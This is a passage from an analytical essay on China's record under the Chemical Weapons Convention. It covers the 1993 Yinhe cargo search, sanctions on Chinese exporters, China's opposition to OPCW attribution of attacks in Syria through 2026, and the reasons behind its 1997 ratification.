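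### The *Yinhe*

In the summer of 1993, six months after China signed the Convention, American intelligence agencies reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship belonged to the China Ocean Shipping Company (COSCO) and had left China in mid-July. The suspected cargo was thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard agent, and thionyl chloride, which is used to make nerve agents.

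John Tkacik, then the State Department's chief China analyst, described the affair in a 2001 interview that van Heijst (2018) excerpted in *Spy vs Spy*. The report went to the White House, where the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, was determined to keep the cargo from reaching Iran. American officials worried that China would get rid of the evidence if they told it too much, so they first asked the Chinese foreign ministry in general terms whether Chinese law allowed companies to sell such a chemical abroad. The ministry replied the next day that selling it to Iran would be illegal. The American ambassador, Stapleton Roy, then made the accusation, after the ship had left Chinese waters.

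China said it had checked and the chemicals were not on board the *Yinhe*. The Los Angeles Times article *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that the Americans first tried quietly to persuade China to call the ship home. In early August Beijing made the dispute public and accused Washington of bullying. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, and American diplomats spent days looking for a Gulf state that would let it dock for a search. President Jiang Zemin personally denied the charge to visiting members of Congress, and China offered a check in Dubai, as The Independent reported.

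By 24 August the governments were close to a different arrangement, under which the ship would go to the Saudi port of Dammam and Saudi officials would direct the search, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993). The search began on 28 August, with Chinese officials taking part and American experts present. Tkacik recalled that the Americans went straight to the container they suspected and found toys and ballpoint pens. The teams then examined the rest of the ship's roughly 600 containers.

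A Chinese spokesman, Wu Jianmin, announced on 2 September that neither chemical was aboard. Two days later the State Department admitted that the search had found no evidence of either. The department called the inconvenience to the ship "unfortunate" but did not apologize.

China demanded a public apology and compensation, which COSCO put at $12.93 million for lost revenue and damage to its reputation. COSCO also threatened to go to court. The State Department refused to pay, saying that China had fully consented to the search and that the United States had warned beforehand that it would not accept financial liability. Both statements may be true, but China consented while American warships were following its ship.

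Some American officials still believed that the chemicals had been on the *Yinhe* when it left China and that someone had unloaded them or thrown them overboard. Tkacik's account makes it hard to believe that they were thrown overboard, because customs officers in Singapore had found the containers packed so tightly that nobody could open the doors. American military attachés also watched the ship for the 12 hours it spent in port in Jakarta. Tkacik thought that either the suspected cargo had never been loaded or China had deliberately given the Americans false information, but could not say which.

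A senior official still believed that the chemicals had been on board at the start, but told the Los Angeles Times that what mattered was showing that the United States would act. The newspaper's *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that Beijing immediately argued that if American intelligence was wrong about the *Yinhe*, it might also be wrong about Chinese missile parts for Pakistan, over which Washington had just imposed sanctions. According to Tkacik, Chinese officials cited the ship for years afterward whenever Americans brought them intelligence about arms sales.

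The search is also the nearest China has come to a challenge inspection, although it took place at sea and in a foreign port, before the Convention was in force. A rival made a specific accusation, China resisted and then gave way, and a third country led the search, which came up clean and helped China a great deal.

In its statement after the search, China's foreign ministry acknowledged that the government already had "clear-cut orders" against exporting the two chemicals to certain regions, a point China has not stressed since. So in 1993 China too was refusing to sell ordinary industrial chemicals to particular places because of what buyers there might do with them.

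### Sanctions over sales to Iran

On 22 May 1997, 23 days after the Convention took effect, the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, announced sanctions on eight Chinese individuals and companies. She said they had sold Iran weapons ingredients and production equipment. For a year, American government agencies could not do business with them, and Americans could not import their goods. Albright added that there was no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. The next day China's foreign ministry called the sanctions "totally groundless" and demanded that Washington lift them.

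In June 2001 the United States imposed sanctions on Jiangsu Yongli Chemicals for transfers to Iran. A Chinese spokesperson replied that the trade was normal and that China managed such exports strictly according to the Convention's lists. That may have been accurate, but it did not answer the charge, because a company can help a weapons programme with goods that are not on those lists.

In January 2002 the United States punished two more Chinese companies and a broker. The State Department said they had sent Iran equipment controlled by the Australia Group, whose control list China had no part in writing. American law allowed this, since Washington was only closing its own market and contracts to them. But Iran had by then joined the Convention, and Article XI was supposed to free trade between members.

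Further sanctions followed in July 2002, and NTI lists others in 2004 and 2005. Jiangsu Yongli was among those named again in 2002, but this does not necessarily show that the first penalty had failed. The second round covered sales between September 2000 and October 2001, so it may have punished deals made before the first. China's own commerce ministry later weakened the country's denials by disclosing that it had stopped private companies from sending sodium cyanide, potassium bifluoride and glass-lined equipment to Iran and North Korea. Chemists use glass-lined vessels for corrosive reactions, including some that produce weapons agents.

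### How China moved towards the Group's lists

Beijing rejected the accusations but tightened its rules. In December 1997 it required companies to get approval from three ministries before exporting chemicals related to weapons. In June 1998, when President Bill Clinton visited Beijing, China announced controls on 10 of the 20 chemicals that were on the Group's list but not on the Convention's. It put them in its third category of controlled chemicals, alongside those on Schedule 3.

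The rules of October 2002 added ten more chemicals, which closed the gap of 20, and extended the controls to equipment and technology. Exporters needed a licence. Foreign buyers had to guarantee that they would not use the goods for chemical weapons, and needed Beijing's consent to resell them or use them for another purpose. The rules also contained a catch-all clause. DeSutter told the American commission in 2003 that this clause allowed China to control unlisted goods if the exporter had been told, or had reason to believe, that they were going to a weapons programme.

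The catch-all clause gives Chinese officials much the same discretion that China objects to when others use it. They can block the sale of an unlisted chemical to another member of the Convention if they are suspicious of the customer. China could answer that it decides alone and does not coordinate refusals with a bloc of allies. That difference is real, but a refusal has much the same effect on the company that loses its supplier.

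American pressure probably helped bring about the changes. DeSutter argued that China had made promises on missile exports only under the threat of sanctions or in response to them. The timing of the chemical rules was similar. The 1998 additions coincided with a presidential visit, and the 2002 rules followed three rounds of sanctions in sixteen months. China's trade with the United States was worth about $120 billion in 2002, so any large Chinese exporter had more to lose there than it could earn in Iran. But pressure does not explain everything, because China had already announced controls on chemical exports in 1995, before any of these penalties.

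China has not joined the Australia Group, but NTI reports that the two have consulted regularly since 2006 and describes China's chemical controls as in line with the Group's lists. In a later statement, the Group renewed its commitment to work with non-members "such as China" and suggested sharing experience of enforcement.

Beijing is willing to join some export control groups. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, in May 2004. According to a study published by the UK government, it also applied to join the equivalent group for missiles, but the members had not invited it in. In *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), China's foreign ministry says that its export system draws on the experience of the existing control groups. China evidently finds their technical work useful, but it objects to controls that others use against it.

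### Exports and sanctions up to 2026

China has since rebuilt the legal basis for its controls. It passed a general export control law in 2020 and amended the chemical list in 2022. In 2024 it issued new regulations on goods with both civilian and military uses, and combined its nuclear, biological, chemical and missile lists into one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains that the older regulations on controlled chemicals still take precedence for the chemicals they cover, and that the industry ministry applies the new law to anything they don't address.

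Enforcement has been the weaker part of China's export controls. NTI attributed this to the number of small companies, a shortage of expertise and local officials' reluctance to confront powerful state-owned businesses. China publicizes few enforcement cases, so it is hard to tell how often the rules stop a shipment. In 2003 DeSutter thought there were too many suspicious sales for poor enforcement to be the whole explanation, but conceded that Washington did not know how much the Chinese authorities knew about the sales.

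The main American complaints now concern goods other than chemicals. The Washington Times (2026), summarizing a Congressional Research Service briefing, reported that the United States had imposed sanctions on numerous Chinese companies and individuals since 2024 over nuclear and missile technology. In April 2026 the State Department described Chinese companies as a major source of equipment for Iran's ballistic missiles. The newspaper mentions no sanctions over chemical weapons. China's record on chemical exports may have improved, or the briefing may have left such sanctions out because it was about nuclear and missile trade.

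China continues to press its case in larger forums. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on peaceful uses for the third time. The resolution urges governments to lift undue restrictions on developing countries. In November 2025 the Chinese delegation to the OPCW asked the organization to give peaceful use more prominence. China also offers some of what Article XI promises by letting specialists from developing countries train at its chemical plants.

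At its June 2026 meeting, the Australia Group (2026) expressed grave concern about the alleged use of chloropicrin against Ukraine and called on all countries to control exports of it strictly. Chloropicrin was used as a choking agent in the First World War, and farmers use it to fumigate soil. Because it is on Schedule 3 and Russia belongs to the Convention, the treaty does not require an end-use certificate for exports to Russia. Exporters are bound only by the general duty not to assist a weapons programme and by any licence requirement their own government imposes.

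A government can also declare that it will follow the Group's rules without becoming a member. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro did in 2025. China has controlled most of the same goods for more than twenty years but has made no such declaration. Doing so would mean formally accepting rules that other countries write and can change without China.

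## China's opposition to naming who used chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2015 China voted to let international investigators name who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Since 2018 it has opposed giving the OPCW the same power. The task hardly changed, but it moved from the UN Security Council, where China has a veto, to the OPCW, where a two-thirds majority can outvote it.

### From finding sarin to naming its user

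Traces of sarin, a nerve agent, in a crater and in the blood of the dead show that someone used a chemical weapon. To name who used it, investigators must also work out where the sarin came from, what delivered it and who controlled the aircraft or launcher.

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria had a mandate only to establish whether chemical weapons had been used. In 2015 the Security Council therefore set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify those responsible. The mechanism blamed the Syrian armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, the Syrian government for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, and the Islamic State group for attacks at Marea and Um-Housh. Russia, the Syrian government's main backer, vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate in November 2017, according to The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* (2021), an analysis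 on a specialist blog.

In June 2018, the OPCW's members revived the task of identifying who used chemical weapons in Syria. Their decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), told the Secretariat to do this by reporting "all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons, and the Secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team for the work. The team can investigate a case only if the Fact-Finding Mission has found that use occurred or was likely, and it can't reopen cases on which the joint body reported. It sends its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. It can't punish anyone, but the Secretariat must preserve the team's information and share it with UN investigators who prepare criminal cases.

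The team's standard is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the proof a criminal court needs to convict. In its first report, in April 2020, the team applied this standard to three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026), written by the head of a Syrian human rights group, recounts that the team concluded the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once, against a hospital. A year after its first report, the team blamed Syria for another attack, at Saraqib in February 2018.

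### How China voted

| Date and body | Proposal | For, against, abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015, Security Council | Create the joint body | 15–0–0 | For |
| February 2017, Security Council | Impose sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria | 9–3–3 | Against (veto) |
| 16 November 2017, Security Council | Renew the joint body | 11–2–2 | Abstained |
| June 2018, OPCW Conference | Let the OPCW identify perpetrators | 82–24–26 | Against |
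| November 2018, OPCW Conference | Review how to carry out the June decision | 30–82–31 | Co-sponsor |
| July 2020, Executive Council | Give Syria 90 days to correct its declaration | 29–3–9 | Against |
| April 2021, OPCW Conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87–15–34 | Against |

China was more cautious at the UN Security Council than at the OPCW. In the Council, it joined Russia in vetoing sanctions in February 2017, but abstained that November when Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint body's mandate. At the OPCW, it opposed even holding the meeting at which members would vote. McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a chapter for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, quotes a joint statement by China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela before the June 2018 session. The five countries doubted that the 11 countries requesting the session, including Japan, Britain and the United States, were "really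 concerned about fulfilling their commitments" under the Convention.

That November, China and Russia proposed a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out the June decision. A British ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2018) listed China among the countries trying to reverse the decision. The proposal as McLeish describes it did not go that far, although a long review could have kept the team from starting.

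Opponents also tried to block the budget. In October 2018 the draft budget for 2019 got 27 votes in the Executive Council, one short of the 28 it needed. The full Conference then passed it by 99 votes to 27. It contained a 2.4 per cent increase, partly for the attribution work in Syria and partly for computer security, after Dutch intelligence had caught Russian officers preparing to hack the OPCW. McLeish gives only totals for the budget votes, not how China voted. The totals are also a poor guide to opinion on attribution because, according to The Trench, some governments voted against budgets because they wanted more money for international cooperation. In 2021 the budget for 2022 and 2023 passed by 102 votes to 12, according to Quinn (2021), in *OPCW*, a summary of that year's conference. China calls its funding of the organisation stable, so it does not seem to have withheld its share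 over a team it considers unlawful.

The suspension in April 2021 followed from the Ltamenah report. In July 2020 the Council had given Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind those attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons it still had, and fix the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and France then proposed on behalf of 46 countries that it lose its rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. The Oman Observer reported that China was among the 15 countries that voted no. Syria remained a member and kept all its duties.

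### The argument that the decision exceeded the treaty

China's main objection is legal. Tan (2023), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Tan Jian*, said that both the 2018 decision and the team "exceed the mandate of the Convention". Russia made this objection more fully in 2018. Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, rejected the decision outright, and McLeish quotes the Russian delegation's reason, which was that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states and that attribution is an important part of that power.

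The Russian argument confuses saying who dropped a bomb with coercion, which may follow but is a separate act. The 2018 decision also cites several parts of the Convention in support. The Conference may take decisions on any matter within the treaty's scope and must review whether members comply. Under a cited paragraph of the verification annex, investigators of an alleged attack must report anything they learn that might help identify the weapon's origin, such as impurities in a sample.

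Still, naming an air force as the attacker goes well beyond reporting an impurity. The Convention does not mention a standing team to identify perpetrators, and the decision stretches the word "origin" to include perpetrators. Opponents said in 2018 that a change this large needed an amendment conference. Amending the Convention would have settled the legal doubt, but a single vote against defeats an amendment, so Syria could have blocked an investigation of itself.

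Attribution is also more closely tied to ordinary verification than China acknowledges. Syria said in 2013 that it had declared all its chemical weapons. If its air force dropped sarin in 2017, either that declaration was false or Syria had made more sarin since. The OPCW can't tell whether the attack casts doubt on the declaration until it knows whose sarin was used, and China supports checking declarations more readily than any other part of the OPCW's work.

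The legal objection is weakest against the suspension, because the Convention expressly lets the Conference restrict the rights of a member that fails to fix a problem with its compliance. Members had never used this power before.

### The complaint about voting

China complained in the *Chinese Delegation's Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020) that at the OPCW "Dialogue is replaced by voting". It said some members had forced through the 2018 decision and were now forcing through another before anyone had answered the questions about the first.

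The Convention provides for such votes. If members can't agree on a matter of substance, the chair must postpone the decision for 24 hours and try to help them reach agreement. After that, a two-thirds majority of those voting yes or no can decide. China and Russia used the same procedure in November 2018, when their own draft was heavily defeated in a roll-call vote.

The votes have nonetheless made it harder for members to agree elsewhere. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that the 2018 review conference ended without a joint document, partly because governments could not agree on what to say about attribution and Syria. But a strict consensus rule would have been worse, because Syria, the country accused of gassing its own people, could have blocked each step against it.

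### The argument about evidence

In 2019 the Chinese Foreign Ministry published a statement to the Executive Council that set out China's doubts about the investigations. China said that investigators had to follow the verification annex's procedures and that the Council should "stringently supervise" them. It also asked the Secretariat to explain how the Fact-Finding Mission had reached its conclusions about the April 2018 attack on the town of Douma, since press reports had shown that some OPCW staff disagreed.

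That request was fair, because a finding that other governments may base sanctions on should hold up to questions about its method, and disagreement among the inspectors is a good reason to raise such questions. The demand for close supervision is harder to accept, because some governments on the Council are allies or enemies of the accused and would be overseeing an inquiry whose outcome mattered to them.

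In January 2023 the team blamed the Syrian air force for the Douma attack. Two months later Tan warned against "presumed guilt" before the truth was known, but did not say what was wrong with the new report. By then the team had named a perpetrator in several cases and explained its reasons in each, so a general warning no longer did much to answer its findings.

Inspectors also cannot follow strict procedures if a government denies them access. Assad's government did not cooperate with the team, and Abdulghany says it obstructed investigations and concealed information. If the OPCW discarded every finding that fell short of the annex's normal procedures, a government could protect itself by keeping the inspectors out.

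### The charge of politicisation

China said in 2020 that some countries were turning the OPCW into a geopolitical tool to "suppress others". The votes give this charge some support. All 28 Western group members that voted yes or no in 2021 voted to suspend Syria, compared with only 11 of the 52 African members.

But only one African country voted against the suspension. In every region, more countries voted for it than against it, including in Asia, where the vote was 16 to 9. Most of the developing world abstained, stayed away or did not register, so neither side can claim to speak for it. The joint body also made findings against Islamic State, which makes it hard to argue that investigators were only looking for ways to blame Damascus.

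China's side lost votes as the evidence built up. Botswana and the Philippines, which had voted against attribution in 2018, voted for the suspension. India, South Africa, Vietnam and five others moved from voting no to abstaining.

### After the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. By February 2025 the new government had accepted all the OPCW's mandates in Syria, including the team's. OPCW staff visited nine sites in March, April and June 2025, according to FDD's *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). China still did not recognise the team's authority, even though Syria, the country the team had blamed, now did.

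Beijing then turned to the team's future. In June 2025 the Secretariat brought its fact-finding and attribution work under a new Office of Special Missions. The next month Tan (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador TAN Jian, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, encouraged Syria and the Secretariat to settle the remaining questions together but opposed "solidifying and expanding" the accountability bodies. In November the Chinese delegation to the OPCW said all members should discuss and decide on the new office and any wider mandate. All members could vote on attribution in 2018, so China presumably meant that they should decide by consensus.

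China made this a general principle in the position paper it submitted to the same conference. It argued that members increasingly "default to decision-making by voting", that this has eroded the Convention's authority, and that nobody should set the Convention aside to create "a completely separate system". It called for major questions to go to the governing bodies after thorough consultation, and for developing countries to get more seats and staff posts. The paper never mentions Syria, so it can appeal to governments that dislike divisive votes but don't want to defend Assad.

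In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets that Assad had hidden (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a nerve agent ingredient to its declaration. The American delegate told the Security Council that the munitions included bombs and rockets similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun and in Ghouta, near Damascus, where a sarin attack in 2013 killed more than 1,000 people.

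These finds show that the Assad government's declaration was false, as the OPCW had said for years, but they do not prove who dropped a particular bomb. Russia still disputes who was responsible. In September 2026 its delegate said that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war and that there was no clear, verifiable evidence against the former government, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Armed groups might have fired an isolated rocket, but they had no air force that could have bombed Ltamenah.

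China has treated Syria's new cooperation as a reason to close the chemical weapons issue. On 4 June 2026 its deputy UN ambassador, Sun Lei, praised the Syrian government and called for a swift end to the matter, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026). He also said some OPCW accountability bodies had exceeded their mandates. At the same meeting France said the latest discovery was "only just beginning to reveal" the hidden programme, in the words of the UN summary. The French view fits the facts better, since 19 of the 26 questions the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration were still open at the end of June.

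On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, adopting a decision that Qatar had proposed with 66 co-sponsors. The 2021 terms required Syria to complete all the measures demanded of it first, and it had not done so. But in November 2025 the Conference had adopted OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which allowed the Council to consider "any progress made" instead, without setting a precedent. Members had good reason to reward a government that was opening its sites. Still, they relaxed a strict condition once they trusted the government, so China is right that these decisions are political as well as technical.

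Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW supervision since 2014. On 26 November the Syrian state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

### Principle or protection for Russia

A simpler explanation for China's votes is that it was protecting a partner of Russia. The two countries voted together at each stage in The Hague and wrote the November 2018 proposal jointly. China also voted no with Russia in 2021, when India and others who had opposed attribution abstained. *India's Explanation of Vote on Draft Decision* (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, 2018) had restated New Delhi's opposition to the attribution mechanism. India's later abstention shows that a government could reject the team on legal grounds without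 voting to spare Syria a penalty that the Convention allows.

Loyalty to Moscow doesn't explain everything. China abstained in November 2017, when Russia needed only its own veto but would have welcomed China's support. China has also kept objecting since Assad fell, even though there is no longer an ally in Damascus to protect. This second point is weaker evidence, because the next dispute is about Russia itself, and weakening the team's legal standing would now help Moscow directly. Ukraine has asked the OPCW to help identify who used chemicals on its front lines, and the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* argues that existing mandates already allow it. The 2018 decision does let the Director-General help any member that is investigating an attack on its own territory.

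China does not object in principle to singling out a country, either. It asks the OPCW's members to put political pressure on Japan, and in 1980 it voted to send UN experts to investigate Vietnam and the Soviet Union. China could say that the Convention requires Japan to destroy its abandoned weapons and that Japan has accepted this duty. Even so, Beijing plainly objects less to accusations against countries it does not side with.

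China seems to want either to know in advance what an international body can do or to be able to stop it, which would explain most of its record. Industry inspections meet the first condition because the same notice periods, yearly ceiling and limits on access apply to every member, and no majority can direct an inspection at a particular Chinese factory. The joint body of 2015 met the second because its mandate would expire unless the Security Council renewed it. The OPCW's team meets neither condition. Its Syrian mandate could never extend to China, but Beijing has reason to fear the precedent of a majority creating such a team for one country. China's ties with Russia probably explain why it campaigned against the team instead of abstaining, as it had in New York.

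## Why Beijing accepted inspections

The Chinese government's internal records on the Convention are closed, so outsiders cannot say for certain why China joined. Some explain the decision by what China gained, since membership protected its chemical trade, obliged Japan to clean up the chemical weapons it had abandoned in China, and committed the United States and Russia to destroying enormous stocks. Chinese officials have made versions of all these points. Another view is that China gave up little, because chemical weapons had limited value for a nuclear power and the inspections were tolerable.

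Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, has argued that a wish for standing and a fear of isolation strongly influenced China's arms control policy. Medeiros puts more weight on American pressure and incentives and describes a growing community of Chinese arms control specialists who shaped policy from within.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. But each would have led China to act differently and at different times, and most of the dates are public, so the explanations can be checked against what China did.

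### From approval to ratification

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 1996 | The White House has the US Senate's vote on the Convention postponed |
| 31 October 1996 | Hungary becomes the 65th country to ratify, which starts a 180-day countdown |
| End of 1996 | China's legislature approves ratification |
| March 1997 | China issues detailed rules on controlled chemicals |
| 10 April 1997 | China and Japan hold their first joint task force meeting on the abandoned weapons |
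| 24 April 1997 | The US Senate approves the Convention |
| 25 April 1997 | China and the United States ratify |
| 29 April 1997 | The Convention takes effect |
| 6–24 May 1997 | Members hold their first conference |

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) says that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decided on ratification in 1996. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies dates the decision to 25 April 1997, but it relies on an OPCW list of members and probably confused the committee's vote with the day China deposited its ratification document at the UN, the step that binds a country.

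China waited almost four months after its legislature agreed. If it had only wanted to meet the deadline, it could have ratified in January. The new rules on chemicals and the meeting with Japan may explain part of the delay, but neither explains why China chose that Friday.

The American vote explains it better. The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26, and President Clinton spoke a few minutes later, at 10.51 p.m. Washington time, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). It was then 10.51 the next morning in Beijing, so Chinese officials had roughly ten hours before UN offices opened in New York. They had presumably sent the document there in advance.

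China held its approved ratification document for months and deposited it within a day of the American vote, so it looks very much as if Beijing was waiting for that vote. The deadline might still explain the date, because the UN treaty record shows that 13 countries ratified between 25 and 29 April, including Bangladesh, Kenya and Zimbabwe on the same day as China.

### What founding members gained

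A country that missed the deadline even slightly would not have been a member in time for the first conference. Under the Convention's final provisions, as published by the US State and Commerce Departments, a country that ratifies after the treaty has taken effect becomes a member 30 days later. A government that ratified on 30 April would have joined on 30 May, six days after the conference ended.

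*Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Kelle, 1997) reports that the founders took more than 75 decisions at that conference. Most only confirmed what diplomats had prepared over the previous four years, but the founders also filled the 41 seats on the Executive Council, elected the Director-General and settled the first budget. According to the Acronym Institute, State Department spokesperson Nicholas Burns had argued in November 1996 that prompt ratification would assure the United States of a Council seat, while late ratification would leave it to follow decisions made without it. China had a similar incentive, and it too got a seat.

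Some of the business had direct consequences for inspected countries. China and India had wanted separate lists of approved equipment for different types of inspection, which would have limited what inspectors could bring to each, but they accepted a single list. India dropped a further demand in return for all members getting the right to examine equipment in advance and to refuse any they had not had the chance to examine.

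The United States wanted the OPCW to pay most of the cost of verifying the destruction of American weapons and claim the money back later. That would have raised every member's contribution. Most members resisted, and Washington agreed to pay, from the start, the costs clearly tied to its own stockpile. Kelle does not say what part China played, but China's contribution would have risen too under the American proposal.

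The conference left 24 issues open, including detailed procedures for challenge inspections and for sites with abandoned weapons. China cared a great deal about both, so its seat on the Council remained valuable after the conference.

Founding membership also opened jobs to Chinese nationals. Western countries were to get three of the OPCW's nine top posts, and Latin America and eastern Europe one each, which left four for Asia and Africa. By September 1998 the organisation's director of external relations was Huang Yu, probably the same Huang Yu who had led China's delegation to the preparatory talks in 1996, according to the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998). The OPCW recruits inspectors from member countries, so Chinese chemists could apply, although it is unclear how many got posts. China also helped with two training courses for inspectors in 1997 and 1998,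 according to Medeiros's *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (2001).

China's wish for a voice explains the date of its ratification well, but it explains much less about why China signed in 1993, when nobody knew when the treaty would take effect. Beijing also does not seem to have valued the founders' privileges for their own sake. At the conference, it backed Russia, Pakistan and Iran, which had signed but not ratified, when they asked for the right to speak in every meeting, but the other founders refused.

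### The military value of chemical weapons

If China gave up chemical weapons because it had little use for them, we would expect it to have had few to destroy and to have accepted tougher checks on them than on its nuclear programme.

China said it had no stockpile left, though American officials doubted this for years. The second prediction holds up better. In 1996, China accepted for chemical weapons the kind of inspection rule it had refused for nuclear tests. It signed a treaty banning nuclear tests that September, a few months before its legislature approved the chemical treaty. The United States had wanted inspections of suspected nuclear tests to go ahead unless members voted to stop them, while China wanted no inspection without a vote in favour. Medeiros reports that the two governments settled on requiring 30 votes in favour. Under the chemical treaty, a challenge inspection goes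 ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it.

Chinese negotiators may have learned from losing this argument in 1992 and bargained harder the next time. But the contrast fits Gill and Medeiros's account of the two kinds of weapon. They write that Beijing regards its nuclear arsenal as a symbol of great-power status and the ultimate guarantee of its sovereignty. Chinese leaders are not known to have spoken of chemical weapons this way.

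The threat from outside had also faded. The Soviet Union, which Beijing had once accused of chemical warfare, had dissolved, and in January 1993 Russia signed the same treaty as China.

This helps explain why China could renounce chemical weapons, but not why it let foreign inspectors into its pesticide factories. A government that wanted only to be rid of chemical weapons would have preferred a ban with far fewer inspections, which is roughly what China asked for in Geneva.

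### Trade and the Japanese weapons

Trade cannot explain why China hurried to join in 1997. The restrictions on non-members would not have begun to hurt China until April 2000, when members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with outsiders. China could have ratified as late as March 2000 and kept this trade. It would have needed certificates for some imports in the meantime, but that was a minor burden for a government with such strong objections to the treaty.

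Trade helps explain why China was unlikely to stay out of the Convention for good. *From Trigger Point to Entry into Force*, a September 1996 editorial in a specialist bulletin, noted that nearly all the large chemical-producing countries except the United States and Russia had already ratified the Convention. It predicted that the treaty's penalties for staying out would bring in more countries. Chinese officials still stress the economic side. Tan (2023), in *中国代表团团长谈践大使在《禁止化学武器公约》第28届缔约国大会一般性辩论中的发言*, called the Convention an important legal foundation for developing the chemical economy and chemical technology.

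China seems to have expected less relief from export controls when it ratified the Convention than when it signed. In 1993 it declared that members should abolish all export controls inconsistent with the Convention. In 1997 it dropped this demand and declared only that the treaty should become "the effective legal basis for regulating trade" among members. Any officials who doubted that membership would end the controls were right. Four weeks later, the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese chemical exporters.

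The weapons Japan had abandoned in China gave Beijing a more specific reason to join, since only a member could hold Japan to the treaty's clean-up duty. Japan ratified the treaty in September 1995 and in August 1996 announced a ten-year clean-up that would start in 1998, after the treaty was due to take effect. The two governments' task force first met 15 days before China ratified, and China submitted its first declaration on the abandoned weapons in May 1997. This early preparation and prompt filing suggest that the clean-up mattered to Beijing.

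Japan was already surveying the sites and talking to China before it had any treaty duty, so it might have paid for some of the work anyway. But without the treaty, China would not have had a legal right to demand that Japan pay the whole cost, and could not have had international inspectors check the results. China couldn't accept these benefits and refuse factory inspections, because the Convention allows no reservations to its articles. The shells were a good reason to accept the Convention as a whole, but they did not make factory inspections more attractive.

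### The American and Russian stockpiles

China had argued since the 1980s that the countries with the most weapons should disarm first. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, puts the declared American stockpile at 31,000 tons and the Russian one at 41,000. Together these were well over 90 percent of all the chemical weapons members have declared. If Beijing meant what it said, we would expect it to have waited to accept inspections until both countries were legally committed to destroying their stockpiles.

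Of the two countries, China waited only for the United States. In July 1996 Huang criticised both for their lack of commitment, and China's declaration on ratifying called on those with "the largest chemical weapons arsenals" to join without delay. The United States joined on the same day as China. Russia, which had the larger stockpile, did not ratify until 5 November. Its deputy foreign minister blamed the delay on the country's economic difficulties, according to the Acronym Institute. Because countries that ratify late become members only after 30 days, China was bound by the treaty for just over seven months before Russia was.

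This suggests that China cared more about American membership, or about the deadline, than about the principle. Medeiros found a similar pattern in China's decision to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Although the United States and the Soviet Union had not finished disarming then either, their progress on arms control weakened Beijing's old objection to that treaty and was especially important in winning the Chinese military's support.

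### Standing and the fear of isolation

The best evidence for the view associated with Johnston comes from nuclear testing. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had frozen grants to China, and Central Asian neighbours had protested about the environmental damage. In July China announced a halt, which it said was partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. Gill and Medeiros conclude that foreign opinion had an important influence on the decision.

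Pressure is a weaker explanation for China's acceptance of the chemical treaty, because there was less of it. A UN General Assembly resolution (1997), adopted in December 1996, urged every country to join but singled out the United States and Russia. The September editorial did name China, along with Iran and Pakistan, as a country whose absence mattered for international security. But China was hardly isolated, since the United States and Russia had not joined either.

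Once the US Senate had voted on the evening of 24 April, China risked being left outside with Russia, Iran and Pakistan while the United States helped to set up the new organisation. The date of China's ratification is therefore as consistent with a fear of isolation as with a demand that the United States go first. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish between the two motives.

The timing of the signature also gives this explanation some support. The General Assembly commended the finished text on 30 November 1992, and Foreign Minister Qian announced 16 days later that China would sign. The text had not improved since August, when China said it might not sign, but by December most of the world backed it.

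Some scholars also connect China's treaties of the early 1990s with its attempt to repair its reputation after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Gill and Medeiros wrote in 2000 that it was "no coincidence" that China signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during this effort. But a year later Medeiros, writing alone, pointed out that the Chinese debate about the treaty had begun well before 1989, and thought the wish to escape isolation explained little beyond the timing.

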